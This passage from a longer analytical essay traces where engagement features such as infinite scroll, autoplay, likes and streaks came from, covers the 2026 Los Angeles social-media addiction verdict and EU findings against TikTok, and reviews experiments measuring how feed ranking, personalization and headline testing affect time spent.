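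The story spread without gaining much evidence. In *Do you know where I heard this factoid about Instagram*, a forum user remembers a version in which the app shows five of ten likes, then two more, then three, and traces it to a *60 Minutes* interview. Lawyers suing Meta, Instagram's owner, later alleged that Instagram held back notifications of likes to deliver them in bursts. They quoted the company's internal research elsewhere, but for this claim they relied on a neuroscience researcher's blog post, published about four months after Mayberry's claim. A federal trial of Meta in California might have produced better evidence, but a $17 billion settlement with the states cut it short (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

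The accusation is plausible but unproven. Outsiders could test it by setting up many accounts, asking helpers to like the accounts' posts at recorded times, and noting when each like appeared. Ordinary lag should be short and should not depend on how often the account's owner opens the app. If Mayberry was right, the delays would be longer for people who had been using the app less. Even that result would not show how the delay originated, because an engineer could have planned it, or software that tests different notification times could have selected it.

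## Infinite scroll, autoplay and other features: patents, designers' accounts and court evidence

Features users can see are much easier to trace than a possible delay in Instagram's likes. Their designers filed patents, wrote blog posts at the time and, in several cases, apologized in interviews years later. Lawyers have also shown a jury some of the companies' internal documents.

### Who invented infinite scroll

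Aza Raskin, an American designer, usually gets the credit for infinite scroll. He built a version in 2006 and has often apologised for it. At least two other teams were working on the idea before 2006.

In early 2005 a website with a long list normally divided it into numbered pages, and the reader clicked a link to load the next one. Infinite scroll removes the click. When the reader nears the end of what has loaded, a program inside the page fetches another batch from the server and adds it underneath, without reloading the page. Microsoft had developed the technology for these background requests in 2000, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces. By 2005 developers were using it widely under the name Ajax.

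One of them was Bill Scott of Sabre, a company that makes software for airlines. In Looks Good Works Well's *Death to Paging!* (2005), posted on 28 June, Scott explains that his team had to show tens of thousands of flights to people who needed to select several at once. He worried that if the flights were on separate pages, users would think their earlier selections had vanished. The team made the pages load almost instantly, and users loved this but still asked to scroll. So the team built a table that fetched its rows as the user dragged the scrollbar. In a demonstration with about 1,000 films, ten were on screen and the browser held perhaps 30. Scott says he wrote a similar table for desktop software in 1998. Within three days, the blog of Ruby on Rails (2005), a popular toolkit for building websites, praised the table's "endless scrolling".

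Hugh Williams, who worked on Microsoft's image search, says that he, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago invented infinite scroll in 2005 after studying the company's usage logs. He writes in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)* that people never left the first page of results in about 75% of web searches, but in only 43% of image searches. A quarter of image searches went past page eight, which at about 20 images a page meant more than 160 images.

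Williams calls the next step obvious and says anyone at the lunch might have thought of it. The "infinite" page stopped at 1,000 images.

In *Object search ui and dragging object results*, a patent Microsoft applied for on 14 February 2006, Farago, Williams and colleagues (2010) describe an "infinite scroll component". They complain that paging through results is slow and tedious, and promise faster, smoother navigation. Craswell isn't among the patent's nine inventors. That doesn't necessarily contradict Williams, because the patent covers a particular combination of scrolling, zooming and other controls, and Craswell may have contributed only to the general idea. But Williams wrote his account several years later, and the patent is better evidence of the date than of who suggested what over lunch.

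Raskin's company, Humanized, released a news reader with an endless page in 2006. Matt (2006) discussed it on 19 July in *No more “more” pages?*, a post on a software company's blog, and readers immediately pointed out that Microsoft's Live.com already had something similar. Raskin replied the same day that his team had come up with their version before learning of Microsoft's. He had an interest in saying so, but the two products handled the scrollbar quite differently, which fits his account.

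Three teams therefore built versions within little more than a year. They may not all have worked independently, because Microsoft's team could have read Scott's post. But each team describes a different problem that led to the idea, and the technology that made it practical had only recently come into general use. This is the pattern of multiple discovery that Merton described. People found infinite scroll without optimization software, and the web would have had it even without Raskin.

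How much credit Raskin deserves depends on how the technique is defined. Scott has the earlier documented claim to loading more items without a click, but Raskin has a better claim to letting the page grow so that readers can't tell how much is left. Scott listed showing people how much data there was as an advantage of his scrollbar, and Microsoft's patent was also intended to give an accurate sense of position. In Humanized's reader, the page kept getting longer as people approached the bottom, which Matt complained turned the scrollbar into "a liar". Modern feeds are closest to Raskin's version.

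### From convenience to retention

The main aim in all three cases was convenience, but Humanized was already thinking about keeping readers on a site. Atul Varma, Raskin's colleague, argued that clicking to another page interrupts a reader's train of thought and "gives them the opportunity to leave the site". Microsoft reported that people were looking at more search results than before, and one commenter on Matt's post asked whether that was really the objective.

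By 2008 retention had become a selling point. That year the developer Paul Irish released a free plugin that let website owners add infinite scroll. The Institute of Network Cultures quotes its first advertised benefit: "Users are retained on the site far better". It is roughly right that infinite scroll came to be used for retention later, after about two years, but the idea was there from the beginning.

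The bigger change was in where people used the feature. Someone searching for a picture of a chocolate cake stops on finding one, however long the page is. Someone reading a social media feed usually isn't looking for anything in particular, so has no similar stopping point. The same code that saves an airline employee fifty clicks can therefore keep that person on a feed after midnight. A commenter on Matt's post noticed this difference between searching and browsing in 2006, writing that endless pages were perfect for navigating "without a definite destination" and of little use for a search with a purpose.

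Companies also began to test infinite scroll before deciding whether to use it. Search Engine Land's *Google Images Testing "Infinite Scroll" Search Results* reports that Google tried it on a small percentage of users, a few years after Microsoft. But tests could also lead a company to reject it. Dan McKinley, then an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, said in a 2012 talk that the company had spent months building infinite scroll for its search results. In the A/B test, people with infinite scroll clicked on fewer results and bought less through search, so Etsy dropped it. Etsy made its money from sales, so it had no use for a page that kept people scrolling past the goods. Hopkins had warned advertisers about blind headlines for much the same reason.

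Some users wanted infinite scroll enough to install it themselves. Hanselman's *Infinite Scroll WebSites via AutoPagerize* describes a script that adds it to sites that lack it. For these users it is hardly an exploit, at least when they install it. Other people hated it. One reader of Williams's post complained that he had to scroll through five days of entries on a humour site to reach older ones.

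### Autoplay, pull-to-refresh, likes and streaks

The other familiar features also began as proposals by people, and most had an older or parallel form.

| Feature | Well-known early version | Stated purpose | Older or parallel form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like button | Facebook, 2009 | Show approval without writing a comment | Similar buttons on Vimeo and FriendFeed |
| Push notifications on iPhones | Apple, 2009 | Deliver news without apps running in the background and draining the battery | E-mail alerts on BlackBerry phones |
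| Pull-to-refresh | Tweetie, 2009 | Check for new posts without a separate button | The refresh button in web browsers |
| Autoplay of the next episode | Netflix, 2012 | Continue a series without picking up the remote control | Television schedules |
| Streaks | Duolingo, 2012; Snapchat, 2015 | Encourage daily practice; mark a friendship | School prizes for attendance |

Loren Brichter invented pull-to-refresh while working alone on Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. A reader at the top of the list was already dragging a finger down to look for newer posts, so he made that movement load them. Twitter bought the app in 2010. Brichter told the Guardian in 2017 that he had never meant the gesture to be addictive, but agreed completely with the comparison to a slot machine. He was puzzled that it had lasted, since apps can now update themselves. He compared the gesture to the "close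 door" button in a lift, which people like to press even if it does nothing.

There is more evidence that autoplay was tested. Robert Sweeney, an engineer who worked on the feature at Netflix, later wrote that it increased viewing hours more than anything else the company had tested. YouTube added its "Up Next" version in 2015, according to the Institute of Network Cultures. By then YouTube had been ranking videos by expected watch time for about three years, so autoplay suited what the company was already measuring.

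Facebook's staff argued about the Like button for well over a year before releasing it. Andrew Bosworth, one of the engineers involved, recalled that they feared people would click Like instead of writing comments. A test suggested that the button did not reduce comments, which helped get the button approved. The test addressed only that side effect and could not have shown how public counts of approval would affect teenagers over several years.

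Streaks have probably had the most tuning. Jackson Shuttleworth, who managed the streaks team at the language app Duolingo, said in 2024 that Duolingo had run more than 600 experiments on them in four years, or about one every two and a half days, compared with one every five weeks for Hopkins's selling plans. People had the idea of counting consecutive days, but hundreds of measured comparisons shaped the version users now see, including how it warns them and what happens when they miss a day. The word "designed" therefore describes the original idea better than the long process of selection that followed.

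### What Fogg and Eyal taught

Critics often trace these features to a course at Stanford University, where the psychologist B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998. He taught that people act when they want to do something, can do it easily and are prompted to do it, all at the same time. A notification is a prompt, and autoplay makes watching another episode easy because the viewer doesn't have to do anything. In 2007 Fogg had students build Facebook apps, which reached millions of users within ten weeks. Harris and Instagram's Mike Krieger both studied with him.

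That is good evidence that Fogg influenced people who mattered, but it doesn't connect him to particular inventions. Scott, Williams and Raskin all say infinite scroll was meant to fix clumsy navigation, which designers had been trying to improve long before Fogg's lab existed. Raskin's father, Jef, had started Apple's Macintosh project and written a book about making computers fit the way people think. Fogg also raised the ethics of persuasion in his teaching, and his model applies equally to an app that reminds people to take their medicine.

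Nir Eyal's later book, *Hooked* (2014), is more direct. It describes a loop in which a trigger leads to an action, the action brings a variable reward, and the user then invests something, such as a photograph or a list of friends, that makes the next visit more likely. Eyal cites Skinner's experiments and uses slot machines as an example. This popular manual taught app designers to use the reward pattern associated with gambling, a documented link that the casino comparison otherwise lacks. But every feature in the table except Snapchat's streaks was already in use by 2014. Eyal based his method mostly on existing products, so his book is better evidence of how the techniques spread than of where they came from.

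### How far to trust designers' regrets

In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin says that he was trying to reduce friction and was "blind" to what companies with an incentive to capture attention would do with infinite scroll. He had gone to Twitter and Google to recommend it as a better interface. His account deserves some weight because people rarely invent stories in which they caused harm.

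Other evidence from 2006 complicates this account. Raskin's own company had argued that numbered pages give readers a chance to leave. Among the 64 comments on Matt's post, one reader said the pause at the bottom of a page could be good because it made people think about what they were looking for. Another warned that people on endless pages would "become Internet zombies". Most of the other comments were about scrollbars, bookmarks and finding one's place, and these two are easy to pick out in hindsight. Raskin may well have been blind to the problem, but strangers who had known about the feature for a few hours could see part of it.

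Regret can also make an inventor seem more important. Raskin went on to co-found the Center for Humane Technology with Harris, and a campaigner is more effective if he is known as the inventor of infinite scroll rather than one of several. He says that scrolling wastes about half a million human lifetimes every month, though he doesn't remember the exact number. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 350 billion hours, or 2.3 hours a day for each of five billion users. This is close to survey estimates of all the time people spend on social media, so his figure counts all of that time as wasted and doesn't measure how much infinite scroll added.

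By contrast, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that the founders of social networks had knowingly exploited a vulnerability in human psychology. But Parker stopped being president in 2005, before Facebook had a News Feed or a Like button, so his account is weak evidence of why its staff built either. Designers' memories are most useful for small facts about their own work, such as Brichter's explanation of the gesture. They are much less reliable on how a feature affected billions of users, because measuring that takes experiments that switch the feature off.

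### The verdict in Los Angeles

Courts can compel companies to hand over documents written before anyone had a reason to apologise. The first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury was brought by a woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, who was 20 at the time of the trial. <br>

She said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that they had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial.

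Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley had seen.

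The internal documents were most useful as evidence of what the companies knew. The Associated Press reported that, in opening statements, Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors Google documents likening some of the company's products to a casino, and a conversation in which a Meta employee called Instagram a drug and the staff "basically pushers". The employee may have been joking. The documents show that people inside the companies had noticed the resemblance, but not that anyone copied a feature from gambling.

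Lanier also questioned Mark Zuckerberg about e-mails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals for increasing the time people spent on Meta's apps. Zuckerberg said the company had since moved away from such goals. These e-mails may be better evidence of where the techniques came from than the remark about drugs, because a target for time spent influences which versions teams keep after a test.

Meta's lawyers blamed Kaley's difficulties on her home life, and YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube isn't a social media platform. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. On 25 March 2026 it found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3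 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the punitive damages were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

Both companies asked for a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused on 9 June and rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. Meta says the case improperly gets around both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, and a higher court could still agree.

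Separating features from content makes sense in law but is harder in practice. Infinite scroll would hold nobody's attention if the page were blank, so its effect must depend partly on the content and on the ranking that put it there. The separation also biases the public record, because it gives lawyers more reason to look for harmful features that people designed than for techniques that consist of showing one person a particular series of posts. The prominence of infinite scroll and autoplay in court is therefore weak evidence that they do more harm than ranking.

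A single verdict also can't establish how large any effect is, because jurors decided what had probably happened to one woman who used many features together. In the next planned test case, a minor from Florida known as R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection. The Daily Journal reports that Meta paid him nothing, though he had reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap.

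### Why inventing a technique isn't what creates liability

Patent law rewards whoever was first, whether or not the invention hurt anyone. In a negligence case, by contrast, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her harm. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the risks the company knew about or should have known about. Punitive damages require worse conduct, such as knowing about a danger and carrying on anyway.

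Kuhl's ruling follows this pattern. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) comes from the plaintiff's side, but it quotes her as finding that Meta never adequately warned minors about harms from its design features. She also found substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for their rights and safety. These findings don't depend on Meta having invented the features. Meta didn't invent infinite scroll, and Raskin, who invented a version of it, was not a defendant. Netflix was starting the next episode automatically before YouTube had "Up Next".

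For the same reason, a company can't defend itself by showing that a technique is *inherited*. If anything, a long history weakens its defence, because the company had more opportunity to learn what the technique does. A *machine-surfaced* technique is harder for the law to deal with, because if software selected it and nobody examined it, a plaintiff may struggle to prove that the company knew what it did. She can still argue that the company should have checked.

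Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states avoids much of this difficulty because it also requires changes to the apps. According to Fortune (2026), users under 18 in those states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift. The apps will lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours, and prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. PPC Land (2026) adds that Meta must hide like counts by default. It also reports that the judge approved the agreement on 26 August, giving Meta six months to make the changes.

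The prompts restore a stopping point that infinite scroll removed. A daily limit is cruder, but it works on any technique, including one that nobody has identified. New Mexico sued separately and won, and ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that a judge there ordered a similar limit for minors of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The settlement with the other states sets no precedent because it was an agreement, not a ruling on the law.

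### What the European Commission objects to

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design and ranking create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks (Article 35). The European Commission can enforce these duties against a platform without proving that its design injured a particular user.

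On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing features that included infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 revenue reached $186 billion, the most it reportedly hoped for. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings about features of Meta's services. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and the companies can answer them before the Commission decides.

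The next preliminary finding against TikTok, on 6 November, was about ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly and failing to reduce it.

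That accusation doesn't require anyone at TikTok to have planned a run of sad videos, so it comes closer to describing a machine-surfaced technique than anything the Los Angeles jury considered. A duty to assess risks also makes it harder for a company to benefit from not looking for them. But the accusation doesn't show a machine discovering an unknown weakness. A recommender that predicts from past behaviour will offer more of whatever someone watched before, and people knew long before TikTok that a sad person may keep playing sad songs. To show that the feed had found something new, the Commission would need evidence of which videos it chose, in what order, and whether that sequence kept people watching longer than an ordinary selection of sad videos would.

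## Field experiments that switch off a feature or the ranking

The Los Angeles verdict did not settle how many of Kaley's hours were due to autoplay and how many to how posts were ranked. Experiments come closer to an answer by switching off a feature or the ranking for a random group of users and measuring whether they stay for less time, or return less often, than everyone else.

### Netflix without autoplay

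Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how much viewing this adds by having a random half of 76 American users turn autoplay off. A browser extension checked the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers.

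Without autoplay, people took 24 seconds longer between episodes and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Sessions had averaged 55.9 minutes before the study and barely changed in the other group, so this is a fall of about 31%. The time between sessions did not clearly change. Autoplay therefore seems to lengthen sessions without bringing people back sooner, though a small effect on return visits could easily go undetected in a study of 76 people.

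The effect on daily viewing is harder to interpret. The study reports 21 fewer minutes a day without autoplay, but both groups watched more than they had before it began, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. If the group with autoplay started near the participants' earlier average of about 50 minutes a day, it must have reached at least 71 minutes, so turning autoplay off cut daily viewing by less than 30%, not the 42% you would get by dividing 21 by 50.

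Even 30% may overstate how much attention autoplay captures. The researchers recruited people who watched at least three times a week, and 86% of their viewing time went to series, which usually have a next episode to play. Participants also knew which setting they had changed. Several said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and Netflix's records count episodes that play while someone is asleep as viewing time.

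Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. One didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. About a third planned to keep it off, and one of them had noticed for the first time how many episodes went by. Autoplay is more plausibly an exploit for those who planned to keep it off than for those who wanted it back.

### Interruptions, and a reminder that backfired

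Infinite scroll is harder for outside researchers to remove than autoplay, because they can't easily put page numbers into TikTok. *Can't Stop* (2026) describes a study that added interruptions instead. An Android app detected when people were scrolling through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube, then either showed one pop-up per session suggesting a break or gradually disrupted the scrolling. Such a study can help regulators choose between interruptions, including prompts like the ones Meta agreed to in its settlement. But the feed was still endless, so the study can't show how much time infinite scroll adds. Etsy's test compared an endless page with numbered ones, but the reported results were clicks and purchases, not time.

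Notifications are meant to bring people back, so their effect on return visits matters more than their effect on session length. A week-long test of switching them off could be misleading, though, because the short-term and long-term effects were opposite in the year-long Facebook experiment that Narayanan reports.

Attempts to get people to stop watching can even make them watch more. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

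Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed those users celebrity videos, so it collected little information that could correct the mistake. The campaign made it show them some, they responded, and it kept recommending related videos after the extra points ended. Changes in what the feed showed afterwards support this explanation, but it is less certain than the increase itself because the experiment randomised the campaign, not the recommender's learning.

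Nobody at the platform was trying to use celebrity content to keep people awake, so its larger share of the feed was *machine-surfaced*. It is a poor example of discovery, though, because celebrity gossip is an *inherited* attraction and the software had not detected some users' taste for it until people intervened.

### Chronological feeds

The usual way to switch off ranking is to show the newest posts first. Several platforms have kept small groups of users on such feeds for long periods to measure what ranking is worth to the business. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less likely to keep coming back, and the differences lasted for months or years. It is therefore unlikely that people just needed time to adjust. The platforms didn't publish exact figures for most of these groups.

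Facebook ran a shorter test in February 2018, turning off the News Feed algorithm for 0.05% of its users. Kantrowitz (2021) reported the test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, using documents that Haugen leaked. These users engaged less and hid 50% more posts, but they scrolled further and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) inferred that they spent more time looking for something interesting. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook document, apparently about the same test, in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling.

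People can spend less time on a feed and still scroll past more stories if they scroll faster. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), the blogger squidgetx, who used to work at an unnamed social media company, describes an internal experiment in which users without ranking showed this pattern.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a longer and larger test with Meta around the 2020 American election, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They gave users chronological feeds for about three months, and time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The Facebook drop was larger than the earlier 3% partly because the test ran longer, since time spent was still falling after ten days in the earlier test. The 2020 participants had also agreed to take part in research, and may have used Facebook differently from a random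 sample.

From 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological timeline. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) compared what this group saw with what users with the ranked timeline saw, and found that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This doesn't establish that they spent less time on Twitter, because the two measures can diverge. On Facebook in 2018, the number of posts people scrolled past and the time they spent moved in opposite directions.

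The newest experiment on the same platform tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. In this group, 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. Among people used to the ranked feed, switching it off made little difference. Of those who switched, 79% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 80% of those who kept the ranked feed.

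On a combined measure of engagement, turning ranking on raised use by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25), and turning it off lowered use by 0.06 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01). The two effects might be equally large, so these results don't establish that ranking builds a habit that survives without it. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from everyone else.

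Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own ranking. Participants received an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one designed to dilute extreme posts. The last two still gave people a positive experience. But all participants had to log in twice a day, so the experiment can't show which feed would have brought them back without that requirement.

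### A feed without personalization

A chronological feed is still personalized, because people choose whom to follow. To remove personalization itself, Kalra (*Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, 2025) worked with a TikTok-like Indian app, given the pseudonym TipTop. Most of its users follow hardly anyone, and the software picks the posts in the main feed for them.

The app normally describes each user's tastes as a list of numbers and ranks posts by how well they match those numbers. From February 2023, two million randomly chosen users had their numbers replaced with random ones close to the average for all users. Over time, their feeds became roughly what an average user would see, whatever they had watched before. Another six million users kept the normal feed. Users in both groups had agreed to experiments in the terms of service but didn't know they were in this one, which avoids a problem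 with the Netflix study. Kalra analysed data from 231,814 active Hindi-language users.

In the first month, people without personalization spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about 2.5 hours from seven. They logged in less often and were more likely to leave altogether. But they viewed only 14% fewer posts, a drop of 35 from 247, which implies about 24% less time per post (0.65/0.86 = 0.76). More of the lost time therefore came from moving on sooner than from seeing fewer posts.

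The table gives the results that measure time.

| What changed | Platform | Period measured | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off | Netflix | 10–17 days | A fall of less than 30% |
| Mostly chronological feed | Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | −3%, still falling |
| Mostly chronological feed | Facebook, 2020 | About 3 months | −20% |
| Mostly chronological feed | Instagram, 2020 | About 3 months | −10% |
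| Personalization off | TipTop, 2023 | First month | −35% |

The best of these experiments leave little doubt that ranking and personalization make people spend more time on a service. The evidence on autoplay is weaker because it comes from only 76 people. The percentages also can't be compared directly across experiments, because a Netflix viewer who turns off autoplay still has a series to finish, while a TipTop user without personalization sees posts that weren't chosen for them.

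### What stays in place when the ranking goes off

When a company compares its ranking with a chronological feed, it tests everything in the ranking, not just the predictions of clicks and comments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that large platforms also score posts for quality, and that the chronological feeds in these experiments usually keep some quality filters and rules about variety. The experiments therefore compare two mixtures, rather than a feed that only maximizes engagement and a simple list of the newest posts.

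Some of the quality scores work against exploits. Facebook gave one random group a ranking with fewer of these scores, and the biggest changes came from removing the ones against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, the group was more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months and then rose above that of a comparison group.

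So part of the long-term loss from turning off ranking may come from losing the platform's defences against clickbait. As with the extra notifications, a short test would have led the company to the wrong conclusion.

Creators and users have also adapted to ranking. The blogger squidgetx argues that ranking lets people publish many mediocre posts without penalty, because the software hides most of them. When a company turns ranking off for a few users, those users see all the mediocre posts, many of which might not exist if ranking had never been introduced. A short experiment therefore overstates how bad a chronological feed would be if everyone had one.

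Friend lists have changed in a similar way. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018. Its author noted that use "immediately drops" without ranking, but also that ranking leaves almost no downside to accepting a friend. A friend request had come to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday." People who have accepted hundreds of friends on those terms will find a chronological feed tedious.

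There is also an opposite bias. Gauthier and colleagues found that people followed accounts the ranking had shown them and kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds still included posts from those accounts, so switching off the ranking removed only part of its influence. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

People who spend less time on one app may move that time to other apps. The TipTop users who cut back most reported spending more time on other platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites but turned to other social media. An experiment on a single app can therefore exaggerate how much of people's day the app's techniques capture.

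When people spend less time on one app, rival apps may not gain all of that time. Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026) describes an experiment with about 3,500 Facebook users and 2,800 Instagram users, some of whom were paid $4 for each hour they cut from their usual use. The economists reason that Facebook competes with anything else people could do with their time, including offline activities.

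Finally, the effects of features and ranking depend on each other, so the time people spend can't be divided between them. Suppose a session lasts 60 minutes with autoplay and ranking, 45 with ranking alone, 40 with autoplay alone and 35 with neither. Turning autoplay off shortens the session by 15 minutes on the ranked feed but only 5 on the unranked one, where the next video is more likely to be dull and people have less reason to let it start. Neither figure is the true contribution of autoplay. A company could measure all four combinations by randomly assigning users to them, but none of the experiments in the table did so.

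### Better matching or a new weakness

Even a perfect measurement of ranking's effect on time spent wouldn't show that the software had discovered anything about people. Suppose a user closes the app after ten disappointing posts in a row. If one post in ten is good, the average session will last about 19 posts. If ranking makes one in five good, it will last about 42. Turning the ranking off would then shorten the average session by 55%, more than in any of the experiments above, even though the software had only found posts the user liked.

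The same would happen in a library that shelved its books at random. Visitors would borrow fewer books and some would stop coming, but nobody would conclude that the catalogue had been exploitative. Unlike a catalogue, a feed relies on what people click on rather than what they ask for, so they may regret some of the extra time they spend on it. Removal experiments that record only time can't separate the time people regret from the rest.

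Netflix offers some evidence on the effect of better matching. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which about two months of improvements to the recommender raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. It also cites a model-based estimate that returning to *matrix factorization*, the main method of ten years ago, would lower that number by 4%. TipTop's normal feed used a method of this family in 2023, and removing personalization from it still reduced the time users spent on the app by more than a third.

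If both figures are roughly right, a fairly old and simple way of matching people to posts can have a large effect, and a decade of more powerful software added only modestly to it, at least on Netflix. This fits the idea that most of the benefit came from learning people's obvious tastes. It is weaker evidence against a hidden exploit on TikTok, which has far more videos to choose from and learns from each swipe. Counting the days on which people play something also doesn't show how long they watch, so a technique that kept them up an hour later would not change the count.

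## Headline and notification tests: what machines found among options people wrote

In a headline test, editors write several headlines for a story and software shows them to random readers. The losing versions stay on file with their click counts, so researchers can check whether anyone could have predicted the winner and what winning headlines have in common. Experiments that switch off ranking can measure how much time ranking adds, but they leave no tidy record of what each user could have seen instead.

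### How Upworthy chose its headlines

The largest public collection of headline tests comes from Upworthy, an American website that launched in 2012 and repackaged other people's videos and stories, often about social issues. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of its first successes. The founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...", and the video drew 17 million views.

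According to Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then chose the most promising ones to test. Each headline was paired with an image in a "package", and a typical test compared four or five packages. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* that the software picked a package at random whenever a browser requested a page. It counted an impression even if the reader never scrolled far enough to see the package. Editors watched the clicks arrive on a dashboard, stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough, and chose the package that all later visitors would see, which was not always the best performer.

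People wrote the options and made the final choice, while the software distributed the packages and counted clicks. The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests, 150,817 packages, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks.

Some of those tests were faulty. In 2023 a researcher noticed that rival packages in some tests had received suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. Matias (2024) traces the likely cause to a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic. It apparently served one package to everybody until the stored copy expired, then served the next. A headline shown in the evening could therefore win because evening readers click more. The problem affected tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. There were 7,004 of these, or 22% of the total, according to the archive's published correction by Matias and colleagues.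 Teams that had already published findings from the archive repeated their analyses without these tests, and their results hardly changed.

### From raw clicks to a winner

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, print the raw counts from a test of three headlines about gas drilling in New York.

| What the headline told readers | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
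| This was the last chance to protect New York's water | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| They could help keep gas drilling out of the state in less than five minutes | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| Only Yoko Ono stood in the way of a disaster | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

The third headline, which ended with "Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got clicks at 1.7 times the rate of the runner-up, a gap of 0.52 percentage points. Chance alone would typically move that gap by about 0.27 points, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The third headline beat the first by 0.68 points, more than two and a half times what chance typically produces, so that difference is probably real.

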